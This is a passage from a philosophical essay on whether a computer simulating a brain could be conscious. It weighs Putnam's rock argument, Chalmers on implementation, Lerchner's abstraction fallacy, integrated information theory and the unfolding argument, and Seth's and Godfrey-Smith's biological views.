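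The same method works for a table with billions of states. If a person's brain goes through a series of states in an hour, we can divide an hour of the rock's existence into the same number of moments and pair them with the brain's states in order. So if following the right table were enough for a mind, the rock would have that person's mind and everyone else's.

Searle used a similar example in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He claimed that the molecules in the wall behind him were moving in some pattern with the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

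Neither philosopher believed that rocks or walls think, so they concluded that something must be wrong with the idea that a mind is a computation. Searle argued that physical properties alone do not make anything a symbol. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but thought there would still be no computation unless someone treated physical states as symbols.

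### What the rock would have done

Chalmers answered Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), pointing out that the labels fit only what the rock happened to do, while the machine's rule also covers what would have happened otherwise. If a cloud had covered the sun in the third minute, the rock might have stayed at 15.2°C for another minute and so gone from A to A, which the rule forbids.

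A flashing light follows the rule even if someone forces the bulb on a moment early, because the circuit still turns it off at the next tick. Chalmers therefore requires a system to have the right counterfactual structure. For every state in the table, if the system were in that state, it would go into the correct next state. If the table has inputs, this must hold for every input too.

Chalmers found that this requirement excludes the plain rock but not a rock with a reliable clock inside it. If A is every odd tick and B is every even tick, the rock follows the two-state rule, because an even tick would follow every odd one whatever happened to the rest of the rock. If the rock also has a dial that someone could have set differently at the start, the positions of the clock and dial can be labelled to fit any table without inputs, including one with an entry for each state of a whole brain.

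Chalmers therefore added that a system with the brain's organisation must have a separate part for each neuron, as in his argument about chips, and that these parts must depend on one another as the neurons do. He calls a machine described this way a combinatorial-state automaton.

The clock fails this test because it has nothing that corresponds to the separate neurons. A system is also very unlikely to meet the requirement by luck, because even one with only 1,000 on–off parts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, combined states, and every one of them would have to lead to the right next state. This is a good answer to Putnam, and it makes the case for a brain simulation much stronger than the case for a rock. But it doesn't answer Searle's complaint about symbols, which a recent paper develops into a longer argument.

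### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, tries to prove that no computation could produce consciousness. He starts from the usual definition of what it is for a physical system to carry out a computation. Suppose that the system goes from physical state p to p′, while the computation goes from A to A′. The system carries out the computation if some mapping f pairs them correctly:

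f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

Lerchner then asks where the mapping and the abstract states come from. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Voltages in a chip vary continuously. They may settle near certain values, but this doesn't make them symbols.
2. To treat a range of voltages as the symbol "1", someone has to decide that differences within the range don't count. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the chip, but it may be no event at all in the computation.
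3. The symbols stand for concepts. An agent gets a concept such as red by having experiences of red and extracting what they have in common.
4. So only a conscious agent, whom Lerchner calls the mapmaker, can turn physical events into a computation.
5. So computation depends on consciousness and can't be what produces it.

He says functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation and computation gives rise to consciousness. In his view, physics gives rise to consciousness directly, and conscious beings then form concepts, which they use to interpret some physical processes as computations.

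He illustrates the role of the mapmaker with a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series represents a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices, depending on the key for interpreting the voltages, and nothing about the voltages themselves makes one key correct.

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that this argument conflates how people interpret a device with what the device does. People decide whether to call a high voltage "1", but the circuit determines whether that voltage opens a gate and whether this changes what the next transistor does. They add that a single series of voltages can fit many computations, but a working computer has many possible series, and its organisation consists in how these would differ if someone intervened.

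The reply seems right about the melody. Lerchner's device goes through its voltages in a fixed order, like the film of the thermostat, so it has very little organisation to interpret. The lamp with two switches would be a better example for him, since people can read it in two ways, but it works the same way on both readings. Ma and Kanai use the example of a triangle on a graph, whose angles stay the same however anyone draws the axes, to illustrate what stays the same when the labels change.

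They hold that a system's organisation can matter to consciousness only if the system has it regardless of how anyone labels its states, and only if it shows up in how the system responds to interventions. They don't think meeting both requirements is enough for consciousness, since many ordinary machines meet them.

Lerchner anticipated this kind of reply, because the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini had already defined computation by how a mechanism works, without mentioning what its states represent. Lerchner answers that a mechanism can have stable states, but someone still has to group them into a finite set of symbols. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend him on this point in *From Maps to Metabolism*, arguing that the physical facts alone don't settle which states count as the same or where the system ends, so even describing a mechanism as computing depends on an observer.

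But the chip already responds to some voltages in the same way. If a transistor switches on at 4.9 volts and also at 5.1, the difference has no effect on the circuits beyond it, whether or not anyone understands the chip. Neurons do something similar, since a small voltage change that stays below the threshold doesn't make a neuron fire, and nobody thinks an outside observer has to group a neuron's voltages before the brain can work.

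Lerchner says that in living things the whole organism is the mapmaker. Its metabolism divides its surroundings into distinct states, with no little reader inside the head. He thereby concedes that a physical system can draw distinctions without anyone outside interpreting it, so he needs a reason why an organism can do this and a chip can't. Metabolism may be that reason, but that would be a claim about living matter, which the argument about symbols doesn't establish.

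Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because its voltage crosses a threshold and not because anything hurts, so a program's supposed pain has no effects. The same could be said of a neuron, which also fires because of its voltage. Lerchner can answer that pain in a brain is a physical state, so it does have effects. A functionalist can give the same answer for a computer. Which of them is right depends on the original question of whether the computer's physical activity is the kind that makes up an experience.

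The LessWrong post *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* makes the simpler objection that there is nothing magical about biological brains. Lerchner agrees, so this doesn't count against him. He thinks a synthetic system could be conscious if it had the right physical dynamics, and Bishop and Nasuto likewise leave room for artificial consciousness. None of them thinks that being a simulation rules out consciousness, and Lerchner would reach the same verdict about a computer calculating a payroll.

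### Whether the computer's parts match the brain's

Even if the labels don't matter, the computer may not meet Chalmers's requirement about parts. In *Are We Sims?*, Beisbart (2014) concludes that an ordinary general-purpose computer bears very little resemblance to the brain it simulates.

He grants that the computer and the brain match in one way. Suppose the computer prints the simulated brain's state after every step. If we pair each state of the computer with the brain state it is about to print, the computer's states follow one another in the same order as the brain's. But this pairs the whole computer with the whole brain, and doesn't pair parts of the computer with neurons or particles in a way that preserves how they interact.

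Beisbart gives several reasons to think that the computer does not share the brain's causal organisation. The computer may store the number that represents a particle in different places at different times. A real particle moves because of forces from other particles, while a number in the computer changes because a circuit has added two other numbers. The stored program also helps cause that change, and nothing in the brain corresponds to it.

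He then presents a dilemma. The computer states that correspond to a conscious brain are physically a jumble, with the same numbers in different places and different numbers in the same place. Beisbart compares belonging to this collection to being "grue", Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if someone observes them before a certain date and blue otherwise. We don't expect laws of nature about grue things, and Beisbart finds it implausible that consciousness would depend on such an artificial property.

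The alternative is that only natural physical properties matter. But a computer simulating a brain has much the same physical properties as one simulating a galaxy. If the first is conscious, the second should be too, in which case the first computer's consciousness doesn't come from simulating a brain.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because the computer keeps a record of where each number is stored. When it moves the number for a neuron's voltage, it updates that record so that later steps can still use the number. All the states in which that number is high therefore have similar effects on what happens next, wherever the number is stored, whereas grue things have no such common effects. Changing the program can also make a real difference to what the same machine does. The computer that replaced the old lift controller would not stop the lift at the right floors if it were running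 a chess program, although its transistors would be the same.

Beisbart's point about causes is harder to answer, because simulated neurons affect one another only through shared hardware. If causal organisation is only a matter of which parts affect which others, the route may not matter, since a signal between two neurons in the brain also passes through many molecules. But if the organisation includes the route, an ordinary computer doesn't share the brain's causal organisation.

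Beisbart limits his conclusion to general-purpose computers. He allows that special hardware, with electronic devices connected as neurons are, might resemble a brain closely enough. He doesn't explain in his argument why the causal route should matter to experience, but integrated information theory offers an answer.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT). He starts from features that he thinks every experience has, rather than from the brain. For example, each experience is unified. Someone who sees the word "honeymoon" has one experience of the whole word, not separate experiences of "honey" and "moon". Tononi then asks what a physical system would have to be like to have these features.

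The answer involves a quantity called Φ (phi), which roughly measures how much a system's parts do together that they wouldn't do separately. To find it, one works out how the system's present state constrains its own past and future states, and then how much of this constraint would be lost if the system were cut in two. Φ is the loss from whichever cut makes the least difference.

The idea is easier to see in a simplified calculation that covers only the next state and cuts connections in one direction at a time. Suppose A and B are on/off switches. Cutting a connection replaces the signal it carried with a coin toss.

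| Wiring | Loss from cutting A to B | Loss from cutting B to A | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch copies the other | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B copies A, and A is set from outside | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Each switch copies itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, someone who knows the present state also knows the next one. If A is on and B is off, then A will be off and B will be on. Cutting either connection makes one switch unpredictable, which loses one bit. In the second row, no signal goes from B to A, so cutting that direction loses nothing. This is why any network whose signals flow in only one direction has a Φ of zero. In the third row, the two switches are separate systems.

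Φ is a property of physical parts that affect one another, such as neurons or transistors, and is not calculated from the numbers in a program. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch also explain the theory's rule of exclusion. When many groups of parts overlap, each can have some Φ, but only the one with the most is conscious. The rule also allows only one scale, so a system can't have one experience at the level of single neurons and another at the level of groups of neurons.

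IIT does explain some facts about brains. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but people who lose nearly all of it don't report any loss of consciousness. Tononi and Koch attribute this to the cerebellum's many small modules, which work largely independently. The cortex is far more interconnected. When researchers stimulate it with magnetic pulses, the response is more complex in people who are awake than in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

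These results support a link between consciousness and complex interaction in brains. They are much weaker evidence for Φ itself, because nobody can calculate Φ precisely for anything as large as a brain and other theories could also explain the results.

The theory also has some strange consequences. IIT implies that a light detector connected to a one-bit memory would have a tiny amount of experience. It also implies that neurons that are silent but able to fire contribute to an experience, while neurons that a drug has prevented from firing don't, even if neither kind fires. A defender of IIT therefore has to reject Maudlin's claim that idle parts can't make a difference to experience.

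### Why IIT counts against a simulated brain

Tononi and Koch say that even a simulation of a brain's synapses and neurons would experience next to nothing. Only the second of their two arguments is new. The first is that a simulated star doesn't bend the space around the computer, so a simulated value of Φ isn't real Φ. This has the same gap as the comparison with the storm, because it shows that calculating a high Φ isn't enough to have one, but not whether the computer has a high Φ anyway.

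Tononi and Koch's better argument is about the computer itself. It is as real as a brain, so IIT applies to its transistors just as it does to neurons. But each transistor connects directly to only a few others, so they suspect that a computer would break up into a huge number of tiny conscious groups, each with very little Φ and changing at the speed of the computer's clock. There would be no large group whose experience could resemble a person's. Adding more detail to the program wouldn't change this, because the connections between the transistors would stay the same.

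Graham Findlay, Tononi, Koch and others tried to show this with an example small enough to analyse, in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). They compared a system of four on–off units with a small computer that runs a stored program to simulate them. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* describes the result as a sharp modern version of the objection to simulated minds. The computer completely matches the function of the four-unit system, but according to IIT it doesn't have the same experience. Findlay and colleagues also argue that this conclusion doesn't depend on what the simulated system does.

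The table of switches helps to explain why a computer may not be one integrated system. In a typical computer, a clock determines when the other parts change, but those parts don't affect the clock. A cut from those parts to the clock would therefore remove nothing, so the computer as a whole has a Φ of zero, although smaller groups of parts within it may have more. The four units have no clock and can all affect one another directly.

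This example shows what follows from IIT, not that IIT is true. But it does show that two systems can do the same thing while differing in a precisely defined physical way. Anyone who finds IIT plausible has a definite reason to deny that the computer has the simulated brain's experience.

IIT has similar implications for an ordinary computer whatever program it runs, so that reason does not depend on the computer simulating a brain. IIT also allows machines of another design to be conscious. Tononi and Koch include logic gates among the physical parts that can contribute to an experience. If engineers built a machine with one device for each neuron and connected the devices like a brain, it could have a high Φ. If doctors then used it to predict a patient's seizures, it would be simulating the patient's brain, but a defender of IIT could still think it was conscious.

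IIT also suggests a different response to Chalmers's fading argument. In one version of the argument, radio relays replace a person's neurons one by one, while a distant computer takes over the neurons' work. If IIT is right, the person's rich experience disappears somewhere along the way, although their behaviour stays the same. Chalmers thinks a sudden disappearance would be unlike anything else we know of in nature. But Tononi and Koch already accept sudden changes. They expect that if surgeons gradually weakened the 200 million fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, at some point a minimal further change would turn one mind into two.

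### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue that nobody could ever have good evidence for a theory like IIT. Their "unfolding argument" depends on replacing a network that contains loops with one whose signals travel only forwards. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* gives a small network that shows how this works. It has two parts, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1, and an input u. At each step:

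new x = old y

new y = 1 if old x and u differ, and 0 if they are the same

The network's output is x. If x and y both start at 0, and u is 1 for the first step and 0 afterwards, the output will be 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. The network keeps switching because x and y keep affecting each other.

To unfold it, an engineer builds a new copy of x and y for every step. The first pair sends signals to the second, the second to the third, and so on, and nothing ever goes back. For any fixed number of steps, the unfolded network gives the same output as the original for every possible series of inputs. It just needs more parts. The argument against IIT is then:

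1. For any network with loops, there is an unfolded network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a given period.
2. According to IIT, the network with loops may be conscious, but the unfolded one has a Φ of zero and isn't.
3. Scientists can test a theory of consciousness only by comparing it with what subjects say and do.
4. The two networks would say and do the same things.
5. So no experiment could show that IIT is right about the difference between them.

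Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside the reach of science.

Tononi and Koch had already accepted the first two lines in 2014. They say that an unfolded network matching a human brain's behaviour would be a "perfect" zombie. Their method, which also suggests an answer to the third line, is to test a theory on healthy people, whose reports we trust, and then apply it to cases where reports can't settle the matter. Physicists similarly use laws tested on Earth to work out what happens inside a star.

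This is a sensible method, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Every human brain has loops, so tests on people can't separate the effect of having loops from the effect of behaving as people do. Several theories could fit all the human evidence and still make different predictions about an unfolded network. Scientists might prefer IIT if it explained that evidence more simply than its rivals, but its defenders would have to show that it does.

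Another reply, from *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, is that the two networks match only in their inputs and outputs. In the original network, a scientist could fix y at 0 with a single clip and affect every later step, but in the unfolded network she would need a clip on every copy of y. This difference is real and measurable. However, measuring it wouldn't reveal which network was conscious, and the paper leaves open whether the lasting loop matters to experience.

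A functionalist should be careful about using the unfolding argument against IIT. Chalmers also thinks that inner organisation matters in addition to behaviour, and so does anyone who denies that a giant table of stored answers would have a mind. If outward behaviour were the only evidence that counted, their views would be just as hard to test as IIT. The argument helps only someone who thinks a mind is nothing more than a pattern of inputs and outputs, and on that view it would not matter whether the computer shared the brain's causal organisation.

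### The level at which the organisation has to exist

A computer simulating a brain can be described at a small scale as transistors switching billions of times a second, at a larger scale as stored numbers, and at a still larger scale as groups of numbers that change together to represent the voltage of a simulated neuron. The transistors aren't connected like neurons, but the groups of numbers may affect one another as neurons do. Whether the computer has the brain's causal organisation may therefore depend on which scale, or "grain", matters.

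If we could group states however we liked, the rock would have everyone's mind. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* sets out conditions for a grouping to belong to the system itself. Physical causes in the system must produce the changes from one group of states to another, and interventions must have regular effects on these changes. The groups must also be complete enough that the system's current group and its input determine which group it will be in next.

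The labels on the warming rock fail the last condition because the rock may go from state A to B or stay in A, depending on the exact temperature and the weather. Simulated neurons come much closer to meeting it. If we know the simulated voltages and the other stored values that affect them, we can usually work out the next ones without knowing where the computer keeps the numbers or what each transistor is doing.

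A defender of IIT can accept all this and still say that only one grain is conscious. If the computer's transistors have more Φ than its simulated neurons, exclusion rules out any experience at the level of the simulated neurons. Kanai and Ma object that IIT treats a computer's hardware elements as its parts, when the system's own organisation may be clearer in combinations of those elements. They also leave open whether one system could have experiences at more than one grain. On their view, whether a simulation can be conscious depends partly on whether exclusion is true.

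Tononi and Koch defend exclusion by pointing to ordinary experience. A person's experience flows at a certain speed, with each moment lasting perhaps a tenth of a second, and nobody notices another experience that takes a millionth of a second. But if there were a second experience in the same brain, the first might not include any awareness of it. After a hemispherotomy, for example, the patient who talks can't tell by introspection whether the isolated hemisphere is conscious. So our awareness of only one stream of experience each is weak evidence that a brain, or a computer, has only one.

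Their other argument is that allowing overlapping experiences would mean counting the same causes twice. If the transistors already explain everything that happens in the computer, the simulated neurons seem to cause nothing further. But we don't usually think that causes on different scales compete. For example, a key opens a lock because of its shape and also because of the forces between its atoms and the lock's, but the shape doesn't add a separate push to those forces.

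Tononi and Koch use exclusion to explain why two people having a conversation don't form a third mind, even though each affects the other. Without exclusion, there might be a mind for the pair, for each person, and for many overlapping parts of each person's brain. Kanai and Ma give up exclusion, so they need another way to limit the number of minds, and they admit that they don't yet have a rule for choosing the right grain. Their main result is that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal organisation at some grain, then a simulation with the same organisation at that grain has the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that this follows almost directly from their definitions.

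Even so, Tononi and Koch could be right that each small group of transistors experiences next to nothing, and the computer could still have a mind at the level of its simulated neurons. This could happen if exclusion is false, so that a system can have experiences at more than one grain, and if the organisation of neurons is what matters.

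## A simulation without ions or metabolism: do timing and living matter make the difference?

Even if groups of stored numbers in a computer affect one another as neurons do, no ions flow across membranes in the machine, and none of its parts has to keep itself alive. Godfrey-Smith and Seth suspect that a mind depends on processes such as ion flow and self-maintenance. Chalmers doubts it, and he and Godfrey-Smith have debated this in a published commentary on *Reality+*, a reply and a rejoinder.

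### How perfect a simulation has to be

In *Reality+*, Chalmers asks readers to suppose that the simulation of his brain is perfect, so the program includes any physical process that affects how the brain functions. He writes that "a perfect simulation of my brain and body will behave exactly like me", and treats this as a reason to take seriously the idea that the simulation is conscious.

Godfrey-Smith objects that "perfect" has no clear meaning here. A signal might take a millisecond longer in the copy than in the brain, or a tenth of a millisecond, or two processes that ran in step might now be slightly out of step. These are functional differences, though tiny ones. He sees no point at which such differences stop counting, so he thinks a copy in another material can only be more or less functionally similar to the brain. Functionalists could overlook this when they described minds with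 tables of rules, because such a table specifies which state comes next but not how long the change takes.

Godfrey-Smith argues that an experience which lasts a millisecond longer is a slightly different experience, even if the person can't notice the extra millisecond. That seems right, but a difference between two experiences is no reason to think that the copy has no experience at all.

Chalmers replies that a simulation only has to do what some human brain might have done, with errors no larger than the brain's own noise. Sandberg and Bostrom set the same standard. Any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond later than it did, so the brain can't be relying on timing that exact. A programmer could also add random variation like the brain's own if such variation turned out to matter.

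This reply clearly works for timing differences of femtoseconds. Larger differences need more care, because some of the brain's circuits are very precise. A practised listener can tell that a sound comes from one side when it reaches that ear only about 10 microseconds before the other, so an error of a millisecond would ruin the simulated person's ability to locate sounds this way. But a program can use time steps of a microsecond or less, and the particle-by-particle simulation uses steps of a femtosecond. The need for precision means the simulation needs more computation, but it gives no reason to think the simulation lacks a mind.

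In his rejoinder, Godfrey-Smith says that Chalmers has misunderstood his target, which was Chalmers's use of perfect copies as a premise in arguing that the brain's material doesn't matter. He never claimed that people could be living in a simulation only if someone had made perfect copies of brains. If the copy is only roughly the same, nobody can say that it will behave exactly like the person, or that the change of material has left everything relevant unchanged.

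Godfrey-Smith is right about this, and Chalmers's reply no longer relies on a perfect copy, but its weaker premise may be enough. The timing in a living brain varies from moment to moment without the person losing their mind, so a small change in timing is not in itself a reason to expect a mind to disappear. Still, Godfrey-Smith has shown that the copy is not guaranteed to have a mind, so the material could matter in some other way.

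They disagree in the same way about replacing neurons with chips. Chalmers says that the fading argument doesn't need the patients' behaviour to stay exactly the same, as long as they don't do anything as odd as reporting that their experiences are fading. He thinks surgeons may be able to do such replacements in the coming decades, which would provide evidence. An operation with imperfect chips would be a better test than the ideal version, in which the patient is certain to report that nothing has changed. A patient who said that colours were fading would be a serious problem for Chalmers. Normal reports would be weaker evidence for him, since a sceptic could still doubt that the patient's introspection worked properly with the chips.

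### Rhythms as well as spikes

Godfrey-Smith also proposes something a computer might lack. He takes the idea from Bruno van Swinderen, who studies fly brains at the University of Queensland. Van Swinderen thinks two kinds of electrical activity matter to experience. One is the spike, the brief pulse that a neuron sends to particular other neurons. The other is a slower rhythm that spreads over large parts of the brain as ions move back and forth across cell membranes, too weakly to set off a spike. An EEG picks up such rhythms.

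The rhythm makes a neuron more likely to fire at some moments than at others, and spikes in turn alter the rhythm. A slight difference in when a neuron fires may change which group of neurons it is acting with. Godfrey-Smith says he would bet that experience depends on all this, but he doesn't claim to know it.

A simulation can include the rhythms, as the one in the opening example does. A programmer could even use memory addresses as a map of the brain and very quickly write the voltage at each place into the matching address. Godfrey-Smith thinks this would still only represent an oscillation, and that a mind needs "a version of the process", perhaps in a different material. Chalmers thinks the computer's interacting parts provide such a version.

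A simpler case helps separate what each of them has right. When two ticking metronomes sit on a light board that is free to roll, each swing pushes the board a little, and the board pushes the other metronome. After a while they tick together. A program can simulate this with a few numbers for the angles and speeds of the pendulums and the movement of the board. The two stored angles will start to rise and fall together. If someone changes one of them, the other will drift and then fall back into step.

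Chalmers is right that the computer contains more than a picture of two metronomes. One stored number depends on the other, whereas the images of the metronomes in a film don't affect each other. But nothing in the computer swings or pushes, and a single processor updates the first angle before the second, so the two numbers never change at the same moment. Whether the computer has "a version of the process" depends on which of these features are essential to the process.

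For some of the brain's work, the dependence seems to be enough. Suppose a neuron fires only when two signals reach it together. In the simulation, two signals marked with the same simulated time will push that neuron's stored voltage over the threshold, even though the processor handled them one after the other. The simulation does jobs like this, which may be what experience depends on. But if experience depends on electrical events happening together across a region of space, an ordinary computer doesn't have it. Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith both say something close to this, and neither has an argument about the brain's rhythmic features that would persuade someone who started with the opposite view.

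Godfrey-Smith says he can't show that the material matters. He only disputes that we have positive reason to think it doesn't, and he puts no weight on arguments about who has the burden of proof. Schwitzgebel does, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*. He thinks that if one being learns, talks, cooperates and plans in ways as sophisticated as another's, anyone who says only one of them is conscious should have to argue for it. This is a reasonable demand of someone who is sure that the simulation feels nothing, but Godfrey-Smith is only betting that the material matters, and he thinks the question is open.

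### Simulated time and physical time

The time of an event within a simulation is different from the time when the computer calculates it. In a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, which a program with steps of a tenth of a millisecond divides into 250 steps. If the program runs a thousand times slower than the brain, each cycle takes 25 seconds to calculate. If a technician switches the machine off overnight in the middle of a cycle and restarts it in the morning, that cycle takes all night to calculate. The program stores the same values in every case, and the simulated rhythm is always 40 cycles a second.

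Seth thinks this reveals a deep difference between brains and computers. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes him as saying that for a computation "only sequence matters". A million years could pass between two steps and it would still be the same computation. For a living thing, time is physical and continuous. A neuron can't pause like that, because it would run out of energy and die.

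But an engineer could make a computer take exactly a tenth of a millisecond to simulate each tenth of a millisecond, so that the simulated rhythm and the machine's activity had the same frequency. She could also give each simulated neuron its own processor, so that neurons that fired together in the simulation would be updated together in the machine. This would still be a digital simulation of a brain. If an ordinary computer lacked only physical timing, this machine would have what was missing, to within a tenth of a millisecond.

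So timing counts against simulations that run slowly or handle neurons in turn, but not against simulation as such. Godfrey-Smith could accept this because he also requires something that physically oscillates in roughly the way a brain does. He allows that it might be made of different material, so his view doesn't rule out every possible machine.

### Seth's case for living matter

Seth gives a more detailed account of why being alive might matter. He begins by observing that designers deliberately separate what a computer does from what it is made of, whereas there was no evolutionary pressure to separate the two in brains. For example, some spikes signal to other cells and also seem to protect the neuron that fires them by preventing a build-up of harmful chemicals.

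Even electronics can become entangled in this way if nobody plans it. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design circuits on reprogrammable chips. Some of the circuits depended on how far certain components were from the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, so Thompson tried evolving circuits in fridges set at different temperatures.

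Seth connects this with an idea from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called mortal computation. An ordinary computer uses energy to keep every 0 and 1 exact, so that the same program gives the same results on another machine. Brains use very little energy, perhaps too little to be this exact. If so, what a brain has learned may depend on the quirks of its own cells, and would be lost when they died.

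These are good reasons to think that a program that left out the quirks would be a poor copy, but weaker reasons to think that a program that included them would have no mind. Someone who simulated one of Thompson's chips along with its power supply and temperature could find out what the circuit would do, and could even use the simulation in its place. The way function depends on material counts against a simulated brain having a mind only if it affects experience as well as performance.

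Seth tries to make this connection with predictive processing. On this theory, the brain constantly guesses what is causing the signals from the senses and uses the errors to improve its guesses. Seth thinks our perception is the brain's current best guess. Some guesses are about the body, and the brain uses these mainly to control it. If the brain expects a temperature of about 37°C and the signals indicate a lower one, it can reduce the error by making the body shiver. Seth suggests that moods and emotions feel good or bad because they are closely connected to this kind of control.

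He then extends the idea to single cells with the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. In its simplest form, the quantity that a living system keeps low is:

F = −ln p + D

Here p is the probability that the system's model gives to the signals it receives, so −ln p measures how surprising they are. It is 0.7 for signals with a probability of one half and 6.9 for those with a probability of one in a thousand. D measures how far the system's guess about the causes is from the best possible guess. Because D is never negative, F is never lower than the surprise. A system that keeps F low over time tends to stay out of states that are surprising for something of its kind, such as being frozen or falling apart.

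Cells stay out of such states by continually rebuilding themselves. Seth argues that perception, emotion and metabolism are all forms of one process by which a living thing keeps itself in existence. He suggests that the free energy in this equation and the free energy in the chemistry of metabolism may in some sense be physically the same, though he acknowledges that scientists dispute this.

A simulated brain doesn't have this stake in its own survival. Its program calculates a metabolism, but the computer runs on electricity from the wall. If the simulated blood sugar fell to zero, the simulated neurons would die, but the computer would keep calculating the state of the dead brain.

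### What Seth's critics say

Godfrey-Smith (2025) shares Seth's biological view but rejects his reasons for it. *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* argues that living things don't act to make their sensations predictable. A male funnel-web spider can live for years in his den, catching whatever passes. If he only wanted to avoid surprises, he would stay there, but then he would never mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea at certain times and never find out whether the timing was right. Seth has answered a similar objection by saying that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that the spider at home is already keeping everything the same, and that reproducing is a different kind of goal.

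If he is right, Seth's link between perception and metabolism is much weaker, because a good deal of what living things do doesn't fit Seth's single principle. Metabolism might still matter to experience, but the biological view would need another explanation of why.

Leonard Dung sets out the general form of Seth's argument, in a version that *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* quotes along with several other replies:

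1. There is some feature that only living systems can have.
2. That feature is necessary for consciousness.
3. So only living systems can be conscious.

Both premises have critics. Against the first, Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could produce and maintain its own parts. Kleiner points out that engineers are already building AI systems that use predictive processing, and chips that work continuously in time. He thinks that if Seth names a definite feature, engineers may soon build it into something that nobody would call alive, but if Seth keeps changing the feature to whatever machines lack at the time, his view only reflects the current limits of machines. Another response to Seth, *Diverse Intelligence*, goes further and argues that combinations of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

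Against the second premise, Matthias Michel says that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that people digest food and fight infections while unconscious. Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea similarly ask for evidence that the features Seth mentions are present only when consciousness is. Examples of unconscious life don't refute Seth, because he claims only that life is necessary for consciousness. Fires need oxygen, even though a room can be full of oxygen without a fire. But we know that fires need oxygen because they go out when it is removed. Nobody can remove the brain's metabolism, or its ions, and leave everything else running, so there is no comparable evidence for Seth's claim. The examples also prevent him from citing as evidence that these features occur only with consciousness.

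Dung and Reichert also object when Seth writes as if a machine could be conscious only if computational functionalism were true. Besides the computation it performs, a computer has currents, fields and a particular arrangement of parts, and its mind, if it had one, could depend on some of these. So a person can agree with Seth that computation isn't enough and still think a simulation on suitable hardware would feel something.

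In a weaker version of Seth's position, consciousness needs features such as exact timing or continuous change, which happen to be hard to get without living tissue. If engineers built hardware with those features and ran the simulation on it, this version would give no reason to deny the simulation a mind. In the stronger version, which Seth prefers, the machine would have to be alive.

A machine might rebuild its own worn parts from raw materials, with the simulated brain controlling the work. The brain would become hungry when the machine was short of power and would die if it made bad enough decisions. Since Seth doesn't insist on carbon, this machine may count as alive. He could still answer that a neuron maintains itself right down to its molecules, whereas the machine's transistors don't and would run any other program equally well. In that case, the machine falls short because there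 is a boundary between its program and its material. A machine without that boundary would no longer be a digital computer running a simulation, so the stronger version of Seth's view excludes simulated brains on all digital hardware, along with every other program that runs on it.

### Why a vat might be different from a simulation

The philosopher Wanja Wiese uses the free energy principle to explain how someone could accept that a brain in a vat has a mind but deny that a simulated brain has one. In a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, he treats the brain in a vat as a limiting case of an embodied creature. The brain has lost its limbs and sense organs but is still a living thing that exchanges matter and signals with its surroundings, much as Thompson and Cosmelli argued. He doesn't think a simulation on an ordinary computer is even a limiting case.

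Wiese is more sympathetic to computation than Seth. He starts from a weak form of computational functionalism, according to which the right computation is enough for consciousness when neurons perform it, and asks whether it would also be enough in a digital simulation. Wiese's answer, as Seth summarises it, is that consciousness needs a match between how a system's computation unfolds and how the system changes physically.

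In the vat, a signal from an electrode travels along the optic nerve, changes the cells it reaches, and passes on through the brain. The arrows in a diagram of this computation would follow the same routes as the physical influences. For an ordinary computer, the diagram might include an arrow from the simulated optic nerve to the simulated visual cortex, but the physical influence behind that arrow, and every other, would pass through the shared processor and memory. The boundary between the simulated brain and its surroundings is also only a difference between two sets of addresses in that memory.

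This explains why artificial inputs needn't be a problem for the brain in the vat. It may receive the same signals from a simulated street as the simulated brain does, but only the brain in the vat is a physical thing with its own boundary and internal causes. Wiese objects to computers that keep their memory separate from their processor, as nearly all do, and doesn't rely on the idea that simulations are never real. If engineers ran the simulation on a network of artificial neurons that acted directly on one another, the flow of causes could match the computation. Wiese would then say that the machine might replicate consciousness instead of merely simulating it.

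Like Wiese, Beisbart and the defenders of IIT object to the roundabout route between simulated neurons. The free energy principle motivates Wiese's condition because it holds that a creature's computations help keep that creature in existence. This makes the match important to survival, but it doesn't show that a system without the match feels nothing. It gives no independent reason to accept that further claim to a functionalist who cares only about which parts affect which others, by whatever route.

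### The brain's electromagnetic field

Some theories place consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field. When charged ions move across the membranes of many neurons at once, their small fields add up to a larger one that extends through the tissue. Susan Pockett, Benjamin Libet and Johnjoe McFadden have each proposed such theories, which Godfrey-Smith calls "adventurous". They are attractive partly because a field is spread out and continuous, as experience seems to be, whereas neurons are separate cells.

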